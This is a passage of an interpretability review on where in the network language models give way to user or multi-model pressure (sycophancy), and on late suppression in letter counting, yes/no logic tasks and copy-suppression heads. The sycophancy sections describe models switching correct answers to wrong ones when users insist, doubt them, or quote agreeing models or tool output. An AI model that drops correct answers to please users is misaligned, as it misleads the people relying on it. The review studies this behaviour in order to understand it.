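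The opinion heads may write something closer to a pointer than to an answer. Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question and placed it in the run for an unrelated question, where a user had suggested a different wrong answer. This made the first question's wrong answer much more likely when the output came from answer-retrieval heads, but the effect was only about a fifth as large with opinion heads. An answer such as "hydrogen" should keep its meaning in a new prompt, whereas a pointer to "the option the user named" has nothing to point to there.

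Which attention heads a study finds depends on the contrast it uses. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* compared correct opinions with incorrect ones and found heads that sycophancy shares with lying. Chen and colleagues argue that this comparison is more likely to pick out heads that track truth, because both sides contain an opinion.

These results fit early redirection well. The opinion reaches the final position before any answer is ready, and the later heads then retrieve the option it indicates instead of the correct one. This sequence doesn't require a component that detects the correct answer and suppresses it.

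### A panel of models that agree

A single user's opinion puts less pressure on a model than several voices that agree. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) had three other language models argue for the same wrong answer to each of 400 humanities questions from MMLU. They pasted these arguments into the prompt, followed by a statement that all three models agreed. They again tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and kept only questions for which it gave the correct answer a probability above 80% without pressure.

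The panel took effect within a narrow range of layers. Its pressure lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. Replacing the residual stream at layers 10 to 12 with the one from the run without pressure recovered none of this loss. The same replacement recovered 38% at layer 14, 87% at layer 16, and about 97% from layer 18 onward. Mistral showed the same rise over layers 14 to 18.

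The plateau is strong evidence against a gate near the output that reads the pressure from the text, and against gradual suppression across the second half of the network. When the clean stream is inserted at layer 18, later attention heads can still read the panel's arguments in the prompt, yet the model still gives the correct answer.

This test could miss a late gate that responds to a signal at the answer position, because the patch would overwrite that signal. But such a gate would need a correct answer to block. Under the panel's pressure, the logit lens showed the wrong answer ahead from layer 17, which is about the earliest layer where it can read any answer in this model.

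Nearly all of the effect came from attention. Copying in only the attention block's clean output raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.230 at layer 14 and by 0.547 at layer 17. The MLPs at those layers had no measurable effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that attention at these two layers reads the panel's consensus and suppresses the model's own reasoning.

The label-swapped control suggests a different interpretation of layer 17. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary answer retrieval starts at that layer in the same model, so the clean attention output there may help simply because it delivers the correct letter. Layer 14, by contrast, lies in the range where the opinion takes effect. The two studies may number layers slightly differently, so a match to the exact layer would be weak evidence. Running a label-swapped control with the panel would show which interpretation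 is right.

The panel also influenced the tested model mainly by endorsing an option. When one of the panel's three models argued for the correct answer, the tested model switched to the wrong answer on 5.25% of questions, down from 75.75%. When the dissenter named the correct option without arguing for it, the figure was 13.25%. A mechanism that registers which option somebody has endorsed would respond this way.

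Kumarappan and Mujoo took the residual stream from runs with a dissenter and patched it into runs where the panel was unanimous. Doing this at layers 14 to 18 raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.176 to 0.599, nearly three quarters of the gain from patching in a clean stream. The dissenter therefore seems to act at the same depth as the pressure it counters, rather than by releasing an answer in later layers.

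### When a probe scores below chance

Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained probes on clean runs to predict the correct letter, then applied them without retraining to the pressured runs. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the final-layer results for four kinds of pressure.

| Pressure | Questions moved to the wrong answer | Frozen-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
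| A user insists on the wrong answer | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Three models agree, quoted by the user | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| The same text, presented as the model's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 1.5% |
| The same text, presented as the output of a tool | 98.0% | 0.75% |

For the middle column, Kumarappan and Mujoo counted a question as moved if the stream at layer 25 was closer to the typical position for the wrong answer than to the one for the correct answer, regardless of which answer the model gave.

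A probe that had lost its signal should score about 25%. A score of 1.5% means that the direction the probe learned for the correct answer now reliably indicates another answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo call this substitution and rightly distinguish it from a loss of information.

The probe may have scored below chance because it was reading the model's coming output, so its scores don't show that the model inverted its representation of the truth. In the clean runs, the model gave the correct answer with high confidence, so the correct letter was always the one it was about to output, and the probe couldn't learn to tell the two apart. If the probe learned to read the coming output, it would score below chance whenever the pressure worked, with no further change inside the model. The scores roughly fit this explanation. When the user quoted the panel, the model kept its answer on 24.25% of questions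 and the probe was right on 18.75%. When the text was presented as the model's own replies, the figures were 2.25% and 1.5%.

A frozen probe at the last layer therefore can't show whether the correct answer survives in some other form. Testing this would require training a new probe on pressured runs, or including clean questions the model gets wrong in the probe's training data, so that the correct answer sometimes differs from the model's output.

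The results were less clear with a single user than with the panel. The probe stayed above chance, and on humanities questions the wrong answer did not score above the correct one under the lens until layer 27. (Kumarappan and Mujoo call this the onset layer, but it is a crossover layer.) This looks like late gating, but averaging could also produce it. The model switched to the wrong answer on fewer than half of the questions. If the curve averages over all of them, the questions whose answers did not change would keep the mean in favour of the correct answer for many layers, even if every answer that flipped had done so at layer 17.

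On science questions that need calculation, a single user's opinion changed the model's answer on 65.5% of questions, and the wrong answer overtook the correct one at layer 16. Patching on 50 of these questions again located the effect in layers 14 to 18. A similar patching test on only the humanities questions whose answers flipped would show whether late layers contribute to the change.

### What the pressure removes

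Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret their findings as suppression, with pressure working mainly by switching off features involved in the model's normal reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 to find the 100 features that the panel changed most. Resetting these to their average values in clean runs lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features that had weakened under pressure lowered it by 15.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for only those that had strengthened.

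But the correct answer's probability rose by just 3.5 points, and most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong answers. Subtracting the average difference between pressured and clean activations at layer 25 similarly lowered the wrong answer's probability by 32.5 points and raised the correct answer's by 10.5. If these features had carried the correct answer, restoring them should have brought it back.

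The features also come from layer 19, after the window in which the panel takes effect. Many of the features that weakened normally respond to humanities content, so they may have weakened because the last part of the prompt was about a panel of models instead of history or philosophy. The result is evidence that a clean-like state weakens the endorsed answer, but not that the panel suppressed a correct answer that had already formed.

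### Models before instruction training

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people rate agreeable replies highly, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards agreement. If RLHF created the mechanism, models trained without RLHF should lack it.

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four model families on the same questions, under three kinds of panel pressure. The base model yielded to the panel at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the panel's text appeared as the model's own earlier replies, instruction tuning reduced the rate of yielding from 92.0% to 37.9%.

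Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten main opinion heads and nine of the ten main answer-retrieval heads were the same in the base and tuned versions of Llama. Training barely changed the retrieval heads, but the strongest opinion heads had more than twice as much effect in the tuned model.

One study finds that training often reduces the effect, while the other finds that training amplifies the heads behind the effect. The disagreement is small for Llama, because its base and tuned versions yielded to the quoted panel about equally often. A head can also carry a stronger signal without causing more flips if the model's preference for the correct answer has grown too. These results give little support to the idea that alignment training adds the whole mechanism to a model that lacked it. Refusal in the survey experiments, by contrast, rose steeply over the later training stages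 of one OLMo model.

### "Are you sure?"

Users often express doubt without suggesting another answer. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model first answered correctly. The user then said the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure, and the model switched to another option.

This kind of pushback changed 38.6% of Llama's known answers, 10.7% of Mistral's and 0.8% of Gemma's. That left 12 usable questions for Gemma, too few to study its attention heads.

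Llama relied on a largely different set of heads when the user pushed back without proposing another answer than when the user rejected the answer and proposed another. The two cases shared only four of their ten most important early heads, and the correlation between the heads' effects was 0.27. The results for Mistral were similar.

The output of some attention heads favoured the original, correct answer when the user proposed an alternative, but worked against it when the user only expressed doubt. Probes showed that several of these heads strongly encoded the correct answer after the pushback, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it.

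These heads are somewhere in layers 0 to 16 of Llama's 32, though the study doesn't give the layer of each head. So even here, the clearest candidates for suppression are in the first half of the network. The study compared only the early heads, so it doesn't rule out further suppression nearer the output.

The evidence for suppression is suggestive but incomplete. The patching score compares the original answer with the revised one, so a head could get the same score by suppressing the original answer or promoting the revised one. The probes can't distinguish these two cases, because the model's own correct answer is already part of the conversation by the time of the pushback. Any head that reads the earlier reply will encode that answer, whatever the head does with the information. Chen and colleagues didn't test the pushback heads by ablating them.

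The matched run is also a weaker control here than in the single-turn experiments. It ends before the model's first answer, so it is shorter than the pressured run and lacks a previous answer as well as the user's doubt. In a better control, the user would make a neutral remark and ask for the answer again. Comparing the original letter's score with the scores of the two options the model never chose would then show whether it really fell.

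There is still good reason to expect a stated opinion to work differently from doubt alone. If the user states an opinion, the model can retrieve the option the user named and leave the correct one unchanged. Doubt alone singles out only the answer the model has just given. To change that answer, the model has to suppress it or look for another, and suppressing it is more direct.

It is unclear how a head at layer 16 or earlier could lower an answer that becomes readable only at layer 17. Perhaps the pushback heads also write a pointer, but to the option to avoid, and the answer-retrieval heads then skip that option. If so, pushback would involve actual suppression, but neither as a gate near the output nor as a gradual decline through the later layers.

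### Expertise, confidence and grammatical person

Wang and colleagues found that a user's stated expertise made almost no difference to how often a model agreed with the user's opinion. When users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediate students or experts such as professors, the agreement rate varied by no more than 4.4% within any model. Stating the same opinion in the first person, rather than attributing it to somebody else, raised agreement by 13.6% on average.

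The paper explains the first result by saying that models don't encode the user's expertise internally, because activations for the three expertise levels overlapped at the last layer. This evidence is weak because the last layer serves to produce the next token, and a model could represent the user's expertise elsewhere without it changing the answer.

Kumarappan and Mujoo found a much larger effect when they varied the user from uncertain to confident, expert and then authoritative. With each step, the share of questions on which the model switched to the wrong answer rose by about 16 percentage points. Their scale mixed confidence with expertise, so the two results are compatible if models respond to how firmly a user states an opinion but not to the user's credentials.

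### Open conversation

Models in ordinary use rarely answer multiple-choice questions, and *Gotta Catch them all* studied free replies instead. Gemma-2-9B-it responded to 948 short scenes in which someone faces social pressure to agree. Its instructions gave it either a neutral character or one of three agreeable ones, who gave way out of warmth, a desire for approval or fear of conflict. In one scene, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private worries about her treatment. All three agreeable characters accepted the praise and did not mention her worries, while the neutral one raised questions about the treatment.

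The worries resemble an unstated opinion much more than a multiple-choice letter does, but the study didn't track them through the network. It compared each agreeable character with the neutral one, so its layer-wise results show where the styles of agreement diverge, not where an honest objection disappears.

The internal difference between the styles peaked at layer 18 of 42, while their logit-lens predictions stayed nearly identical until about layer 23, and the output settled around layers 32 and 33. Similarly, in the multiple-choice experiments, an internal difference appeared before a difference in the output. But different instructions usually leave different traces in a model's activations, which could partly explain the early separation. When the pressure came only from the scenes, a probe at layer 18 still distinguished the three styles with 96.7% accuracy, though it may have picked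 up on the wording of the scenes.

The causal results are weaker than the separation suggests. The study removed the main directions for each style and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the KL divergence from the unaltered run. It then placed the result on a scale between two reference interventions:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{D_{\text{removed}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{random}}} .$$

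Here $D_{\text{random}}$ is the effect of removing random directions and $D_{\text{full}}$ is the effect of zeroing the layer's whole output. The score stayed below 0.07 for every style at every layer. The causal effect jumped after layer 18 by a large amount in relative terms, but even at its peak the removed directions accounted for only a small part of the layer's effect.

Adding the directions worked much better than removing them. Adding eight directions to a run with the neutral character reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. A developer could therefore use some of these directions to make a model more agreeable, but removing them from an agreeable model would do little to restore its objections.

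### How far the results reach

None of the multiple-choice experiments let the model reason in writing before it answered. Wang and colleagues asked for a single capital letter, and the other two studies supplied the start of the reply, up to the bracket before the letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried telling the model to think step by step and disregard what other models had said, which lowered the share of questions on which the panel changed the model's answer from 75.75% to 44.25%. But the model had no room to write out steps, because the start of its reply was fixed, so the improvement came from the wording of the instruction.

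Written reasoning could considerably change what layer-by-layer readouts show. A model that reasons before answering runs through all its layers once for every token it writes, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced. The user's opinion could enter in the first sentence of the reasoning, and by the time the model reached its final answer letter, it would already have argued for the wrong answer. A readout at that position would show the wrong answer rising at the normal depth with no sign of a conflict, because the model would have dropped the correct answer earlier, while writing its reasoning.

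The finding that probably transfers best to moral and cultural values is that the opinion heads in Llama responded to the option the user preferred, whether the user gave its letter, its text or a description. The option doesn't have to be false, or the question factual, for this to happen, so the same heads might well act when a user volunteers a view on divorce before asking a survey question. An experimenter could test this without needing a correct answer by treating the model's answer when the user gives no opinion as the disfavoured value.

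Values may also be easier to shift than facts. In experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo, a single insistent user changed the model's answer on 34% of biology questions but on 78% of questions about the theory of computer science, where the model has to work the answer out. They suggest that pressure works more often when the model can't check the user's claim against a stored fact. Many questions of value have no such fact, though a model trained to hold a firm position on an issue might resist as well as it does in biology.

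## Letter counts and logical verdicts lost near the output

In the sycophancy experiments, a user's opinion took effect around the middle of the network, so a late gate could have played only a small part. The clearest evidence for late gating comes from letter counting. Datta and colleagues asked six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, how often a letter occurs in a word, and repeated the tests on each model's instruction-tuned version. They concluded that the models compute the correct count but that a few components in the last two layers suppress it.

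### Ten thousand letter counts

A typical prompt was "The number of p's in apple is", and the model's answer was its most probable next token. The test set had 10,000 such prompts, with the correct answers split equally among one, two and three. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models gave each of the three counts about equally often, regardless of which was correct.

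To check whether the count was present inside the models, Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every letter at every layer and tested it on words it had not seen. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for single tokens exceeded 90% in the early layers. A probe can't score well on new words by memorising whole words, but it can still use familiar endings. Words ending in "-ness", for example, often share a final token and always contain at least two s's.

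The evidence for suppression comes from about 100 wrongly answered prompts per model. Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each block to measure the probability gap between the model's answer and the correct count, which they used as a proxy for suppression. They attributed the change in the gap across each block to that block.

| Block | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
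| MLP, second-to-last layer | 4% | negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| MLP, last layer | 8% | 7.5% |

These averages hide large differences between prompts, though for most prompts the change went in the same direction.

### Does the correct count fall?

The probability gap alone doesn't show whether the final layer suppresses the correct count or just raises the wrong answer above it. Datta and colleagues also report that the final layer raises the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen and 7% in Llama. If these are percentage points measured on the same prompts as the gap, Qwen's final layer raised the wrong answer's probability by 30 points but widened the gap by only 17 (9 from attention and 8 from the MLP), so the correct count's probability must have risen by about 13 points. In Llama it would have fallen by less than one point. Most of the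 effect would then come from raising the wrong answer, with little or no suppression of the correct count.

The choice of prompts also guarantees some of the late rise. Every prompt led to a wrong answer, so the gap had to be positive at the last layer, and it had to be near zero wherever the lens showed no digits. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) applied the lens to the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models on a related task. A digit first became the top token at a relative depth of 0.75 in Qwen and 0.79 in Llama. If letter counting is similar, the gap could open only in the last quarter of the network, even if the wrong count had overtaken the right one much earlier in a form the lens can't read. Sharpening of the distribution near the output would widen the gap further.

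Qwen answers "1" to nearly everything, so it is usually right when a word contains the letter once, and the prompts it gets wrong must be mostly words with two or three occurrences. A gate that lowered the correct count would also spoil the answers for words with one occurrence. A late push towards "1" looks like suppression of the truth on words with two or three occurrences, but would look like support for the truth on words with one. The study could distinguish output bias from a gate by reporting each late block's effect on the logits for words with one, two and three occurrences. Output bias would push towards "1" in every case, while a gate would push against whichever count is correct.

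This explanation doesn't apply to Llama, which has no such default, but Llama's late effect is also smaller. When a model's answers hardly vary with the word, there is little reason to think that a correct count was ready for output.

Activation patching is the study's best protection against confusing a default with suppression, because a constant push towards "1" is the same in both runs and cancels out. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one attention head's output from a run on one word or letter into a run on another moved the score away from the first run's correct count by 10–15% of the difference between the runs. So this head pushes against the correct count, and its output depends on the content of the question.

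This is still weak evidence for a gate on a held-back answer. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the first run favoured the correct count over the average of its two closest rivals, so the head was lowering an answer that the model usually gave. They also describe the head as part of the final layer, but its label puts it in layer 32, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers. When they discuss the patching results, they single out only this head and mention no comparable result for the final MLP.

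A final layer can also lower the probability of correct answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found this with prompts about capital cities. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, most attention heads added common tokens such as "and" to the residual stream, and the MLP pushed the stream towards an average of all tokens weighted by their frequency. Counteracting both effects raised the average probability of the right capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. They found this suppression across several models and tasks, and interpret it as a general guard against overconfidence, since training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. If "1" is the most common of the three digits in ordinary text, this kind of pull would also favour it in letter counting.

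Alignment training can't be the only source of the late change, because the figures in the table come from base models. The instruction-tuned versions had a very similar profile. Tuning mostly changed the default answer. Most tuned models alternated between "1" and "2", and accuracy stayed around 40%.

### A model that answers yes to everything

A yes/no task makes it easier to separate a default from a gate, because the answer depends only on the difference between two logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. They filled in 30 logical structures with 20 topics each, which made 600 problems. Each problem had one valid and one invalid candidate that differed by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped nouns. The model answered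 YES to all 1,200 candidates, so it was right half the time.

A linear probe at layer 18 could tell the candidates apart. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every structure. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen valid candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one:

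$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{valid}} > s_{\text{invalid}}).$$

The probe scored 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the first few layers it scored at most 0.60, so the model needed some computation to assemble the information.

Part of that information concerns the candidate sentence alone, because an edited sentence can sound less plausible. A probe still scored 0.817 on runs without the premises. But when the edit only swapped the roles of two things, keeping the same words, the score without the premises dropped to 0.592, compared with 0.915 with them, so the model had done some logical reasoning from the premises.

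Villuri and colleagues then measured the margin, which is the logit gap between YES and NO in the model's output. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and it always was. Even so, valid candidates tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to every margin doesn't change it. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, too far for any difference between candidates to change the answer.

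The repair was to answer YES only when the margin exceeded a fitted threshold of about 2.93. At that margin, YES is about 19 times as likely as NO. The threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% when fitted on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one.

That is about as good as any threshold could do. If the margins of valid and invalid candidates follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

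$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The study measured $d = 1.72$, which gives an AUC of 0.888 and an accuracy of 80.5%. The threshold therefore recovered nearly everything that the margin had to offer. The rest of the probe's advantage, 0.964 against 0.887, is information that did not reach the margin and that no threshold can release.

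### Telling a bias from a gate

Suppose the evidence alone would give a valid candidate a margin of +1 and an invalid one −1. Several mechanisms could make the model answer YES to both.

| Mechanism | Valid candidate | Invalid candidate | Order of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −1 | Correct |
| Output bias adds 4 to every run | +5 | +3 | Correct |
| Strong gate adds 4 when the evidence favours NO | +1 | +3 | Reversed |
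| Weak gate adds 1.5 when the evidence favours NO | +1 | +0.5 | Correct |

A strong gate reverses the order of the candidates, but a weak gate doesn't, and a fitted threshold (0.75 in this case) would correct its errors as well as it would correct those of an output bias. A correct order and a successful threshold are therefore consistent with output bias but don't prove it. The effect on valid candidates is better evidence, because a bias shifts them too, while a gate on the "invalid" verdict doesn't affect them.

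Few-shot prompting provides that comparison. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC only rose from 0.880 to 0.893, so the valid and invalid margins must have moved down together, as they would if the examples removed a constant bias. If the examples had only opened a gate on invalid candidates, the valid margins would have stayed high, the invalid ones would have had to drop far below zero to bring the average down, and the AUC would have become nearly perfect.

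Negating the question is another way to distinguish a bias toward the word YES from a gate that holds back the verdict "invalid". When Villuri and colleagues did this, YES became the right answer for invalid candidates, so such a gate should have blocked it. The model still answered YES to most candidates. Of its 40 NO answers, 32 were for invalid candidates, as if the negation had only partly affected its answers.

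The same pattern held across five models and 90 combinations of wording, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ability to rank candidates changed much less. However, a reversed order does not prove that there is a gate. When the larger models had to answer with an arbitrary letter, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows, the order sometimes flipped. With one arrangement of the options, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03 because it distinguished the candidates almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. No threshold can fix that, and any survey that asks for letters could have the same problem.

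As with letter counting, instruction tuning did not create the problem. The 0.6-billion-parameter base model already answered YES to almost everything, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4-billion-parameter base model's margins were well centred around zero. In the tuned 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's.

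The threshold account also has limits within the study. In a second task, an ant walks across a grid and the model judges whether it ends at a given position. The answer cannot be determined from the position alone, and a probe without the path scored exactly 0.500. For short paths, the probe on the smallest model scored 0.704 and the margin only 0.587. More than half of the detectable signal was missing from the margin, and a bad threshold does not explain that loss. For longer paths, both scores were close to chance, which suggests that the model had not worked out the answer.

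Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so these measurements don't show where in the network the bias arises. It could well come from a few late components. *UniBias* (2024) identified attention heads and vectors in MLP blocks that favour one answer option regardless of which is correct. Finding that a few late components cause an error therefore doesn't establish late gating unless their contribution changes with the answer the model would otherwise give.

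### Switching off late blocks

Several studies of other counting tasks have intervened directly on late MLPs, with mixed results. Venkatesh provides the strongest case for a gate. Llama-3.2-3B answers 14 when asked to count ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces, but answers correctly when they are separated by commas. The two prompts are fairly well matched. The MLP in layer 26 of 28 added 1.75 to the lead of 14 over 10 with spaces and subtracted 4.13 from it with commas, whereas a constant bias would have contributed the same amount both times. Replacing this MLP's output with its average from lists of different words also moved the logits towards the correct count at every length tested.

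It isn't clear, though, that the correct count was ready for output before layer 26. The logit lens showed "10" entering that layer for lists of ten, eleven and twelve words, so it may have been right for ten by coincidence. The linear probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but the prompts differed only in the length of the list, so the probes could have been detecting the length of the prompt. With the MLP's output averaged out, the model answered 11 for ten words. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the late MLP that wrote the wrong number never corrected a wrong answer.

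In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the items in a list. Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma-2-27B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Multiplying a late MLP's output by −0.5 corrected 20–25% of the failures on odd-length lists in the Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In a wider test on Qwen, it corrected 84 answers and broke 182 that had been right. If the intervention only opened a gate, it should not change answers that the gate had never affected. Losses on this scale look more like the effect of moving a boundary between neighbouring numbers, which helps one side at the expense of the other. The base versions of the Qwen models also did worse on odd lengths, and instruction tuning widened the difference.

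Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, report a more favourable result. In two models with around 30 billion parameters, weakening late MLP blocks raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low ones. Removing a mechanism that acts only on high counts should have this effect. But a general shift towards larger numbers might have it too, because low counts were much better separated inside the models, so a shift that changed the answers to high counts could leave the answers to low ones unchanged.

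Larger models still give default answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested a frontier model, Claude Fable 5, which counted almost without error up to 317 items and then failed abruptly. Beyond such limits, wrong answers tended to be certain round numbers, whatever the true count.

### Agreeing with every statement

Many survey questions ask whether the respondent agrees with a statement, so a bias towards one answer word could easily be mistaken for a moral opinion, and could also make the opposite opinion look suppressed. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) evaluated ten models on 279 classification tasks and found substantial bias of this kind, called label bias, in all the settings they examined.

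The remedy for the yes/no task may also work for values, because it doesn't require a full set of correct answers. Villuri and colleagues also placed the threshold at the median margin, using only the fact that half of the candidates were valid, and again reached 81%. For opinions, a researcher could pair each statement with its opposite, such as "divorce is sometimes justified" and "divorce is never justified". A model with consistent views should agree with one statement in each pair, so the median margin would be a reasonable threshold. If the model rejects a statement under this threshold that it had accepted before, the earlier agreement probably came from the bias. The threshold has to come from the same wording as the questions, because thresholds fitted on one phrasing gave accuracies of only 63–83% on others.

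A constant output bias towards refusal should affect harmless questions as much as sensitive ones, but the instruction-tuned models in the survey experiments refused sensitive questions about twice as often. Something in those models therefore responds to the topic, though the yes/no results don't show how early in the network this happens.

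## Components that lower repeated words and illegal Sudoku digits

In a few cases, researchers have traced a single component closely enough to explain which outputs it lowers and when. The first case came from GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where Mary is the right name and John the repeated, wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified 26 attention heads that are mostly responsible for how the model performs the task. The name-mover heads, which come last in the chain, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

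Two other heads had the opposite effect. The researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a prompt containing three unrelated names. For the name movers, this shrank Mary's lead over John. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, it increased the lead. (The number before the point is the layer, counted from zero, so 10.7 is in the eleventh of 12 layers, at a relative depth of 0.92, and 11.10 is in the last.)

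These "negative name movers" also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. To confirm this, the researchers passed the representation of a name through each head's output weights and checked which logits rose. For the name movers, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed the sign of the weights, it was among the top five 98% of the time for the negative heads and 12% for an average head.

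Although these heads mostly lower the right name's logit, GPT-2 small still ranks that name higher in 99.3% of prompts, so they reduce the model's confidence without changing its prediction. Wang, Variengien and colleagues speculated that this hedging limits the loss from confident mistakes.

### Copy suppression

A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love", and its output lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right continuation, "war", more probable.

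The head's weights show that it can do this for most words. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. Given the prediction of a single token as input, the head's attention weights match it most strongly to that same token in 95.7% of cases.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues compared two ablations. One replaced the head's whole direct effect on the output with an average. The other kept only copy suppression, meaning the part of the output that lowers earlier tokens the model is currently predicting. If $\bar{D}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{D}_{\text{kept}}$ are the average KL divergences from the normal output under the first and second ablation, the share explained is

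$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{all}}} = 76.9\% .$$

The share rose to 88.1% in the 1% of completions where the head mattered most. The researchers did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

Copy suppression is a small-scale form of late gating, in which a component near the end of the model lowers a word's score because the word is ready for output. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, the negative heads had less to suppress, and this reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task they studied.

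This gate responds to repetition, not to whether a word is true or acceptable, but it could still interfere with experiments on held-back values. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the letter of every option, and a user who endorses an option usually writes its letter again. A copy-suppressing head might therefore lower the score of any option's letter, endorsed or not, regardless of the option's content.

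### What later work changed

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. They offered several theories of why such heads form. One is that they help calibrate the model, since most heads make its output more concentrated, while head 10.7 spreads it out. Another is that models first learn to copy words indiscriminately, because words in a text tend to recur, and later learn to correct for copying too much. They suggested testing this by following a model through training.

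*Copying Before Suppression* tested Pythia models on the indirect object identification (IOI) task at different points in training. Early on, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the repeated name, John, and chose the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts. Several heads were already copying John to the output, but the head that would later lower John's logit gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of John. A thousand training steps later, that head gave it 85%, and the model's accuracy had begun to recover.

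The study then transplanted the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final logit differences, compared with 68% in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. Suppression therefore develops after copying, as the second theory predicts, although the study doesn't show that copying causes it. The Pythia models had only been trained to predict text, so a model can learn to suppress particular words without any alignment training.

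These heads come earlier than the ones in GPT-2 small, at relative depths of about 0.75, 0.54 and 0.75 in order of model size. They also lower the wrong name, while the negative name movers mostly lower the right one. Some of their effect may be indirect. GPT-2 small has middle-to-late heads that attend to John's second mention and steer the name movers away from him. A Pythia head with the same attention pattern could do this in addition to lowering John's logit directly.

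Current models can also make a word less likely by retrieving it less. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions. In Gemma 3-12B, the negation caused attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" to attend less to "Spain", while some neurons promoted an alternative such as "Paris". The main effect on "Madrid" is that it receives less support than it otherwise would, which is closer to early redirection than to a gate.

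The mechanism often fails. Under negation, eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated their original answer in 37–71% of the cases where it had been correct. They repeated it more often when they had been more confident in it. A copy-suppressing head, by contrast, attends more strongly to a word the more strongly the model predicts it.

### Neurons that lower sets of words

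MLP neurons can lower the logits of groups of tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, multiplied each neuron's output weights by the output matrix to see which logits it changes. A suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few related tokens, such as those containing an opening bracket, and barely changes most others. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few related tokens instead.

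The researchers compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random starting point. In all five, suppression neurons suddenly came to outnumber prediction neurons at the very end of the network. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Lad and colleagues later confirmed this late concentration. They also studied Microsoft's Phi models, where both types of neuron were several times as dense as in GPT-2 or Pythia.

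Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found that suppression neurons fired far more often when the next token belonged to the set they lower, such as years, than when it did not. The researchers think these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and work with prediction neurons for the same tokens to produce a calibrated estimate. Lad and colleagues found that the logit-lens distribution became less concentrated in the last layers of some Pythia models, which also suggests a check on overconfidence.

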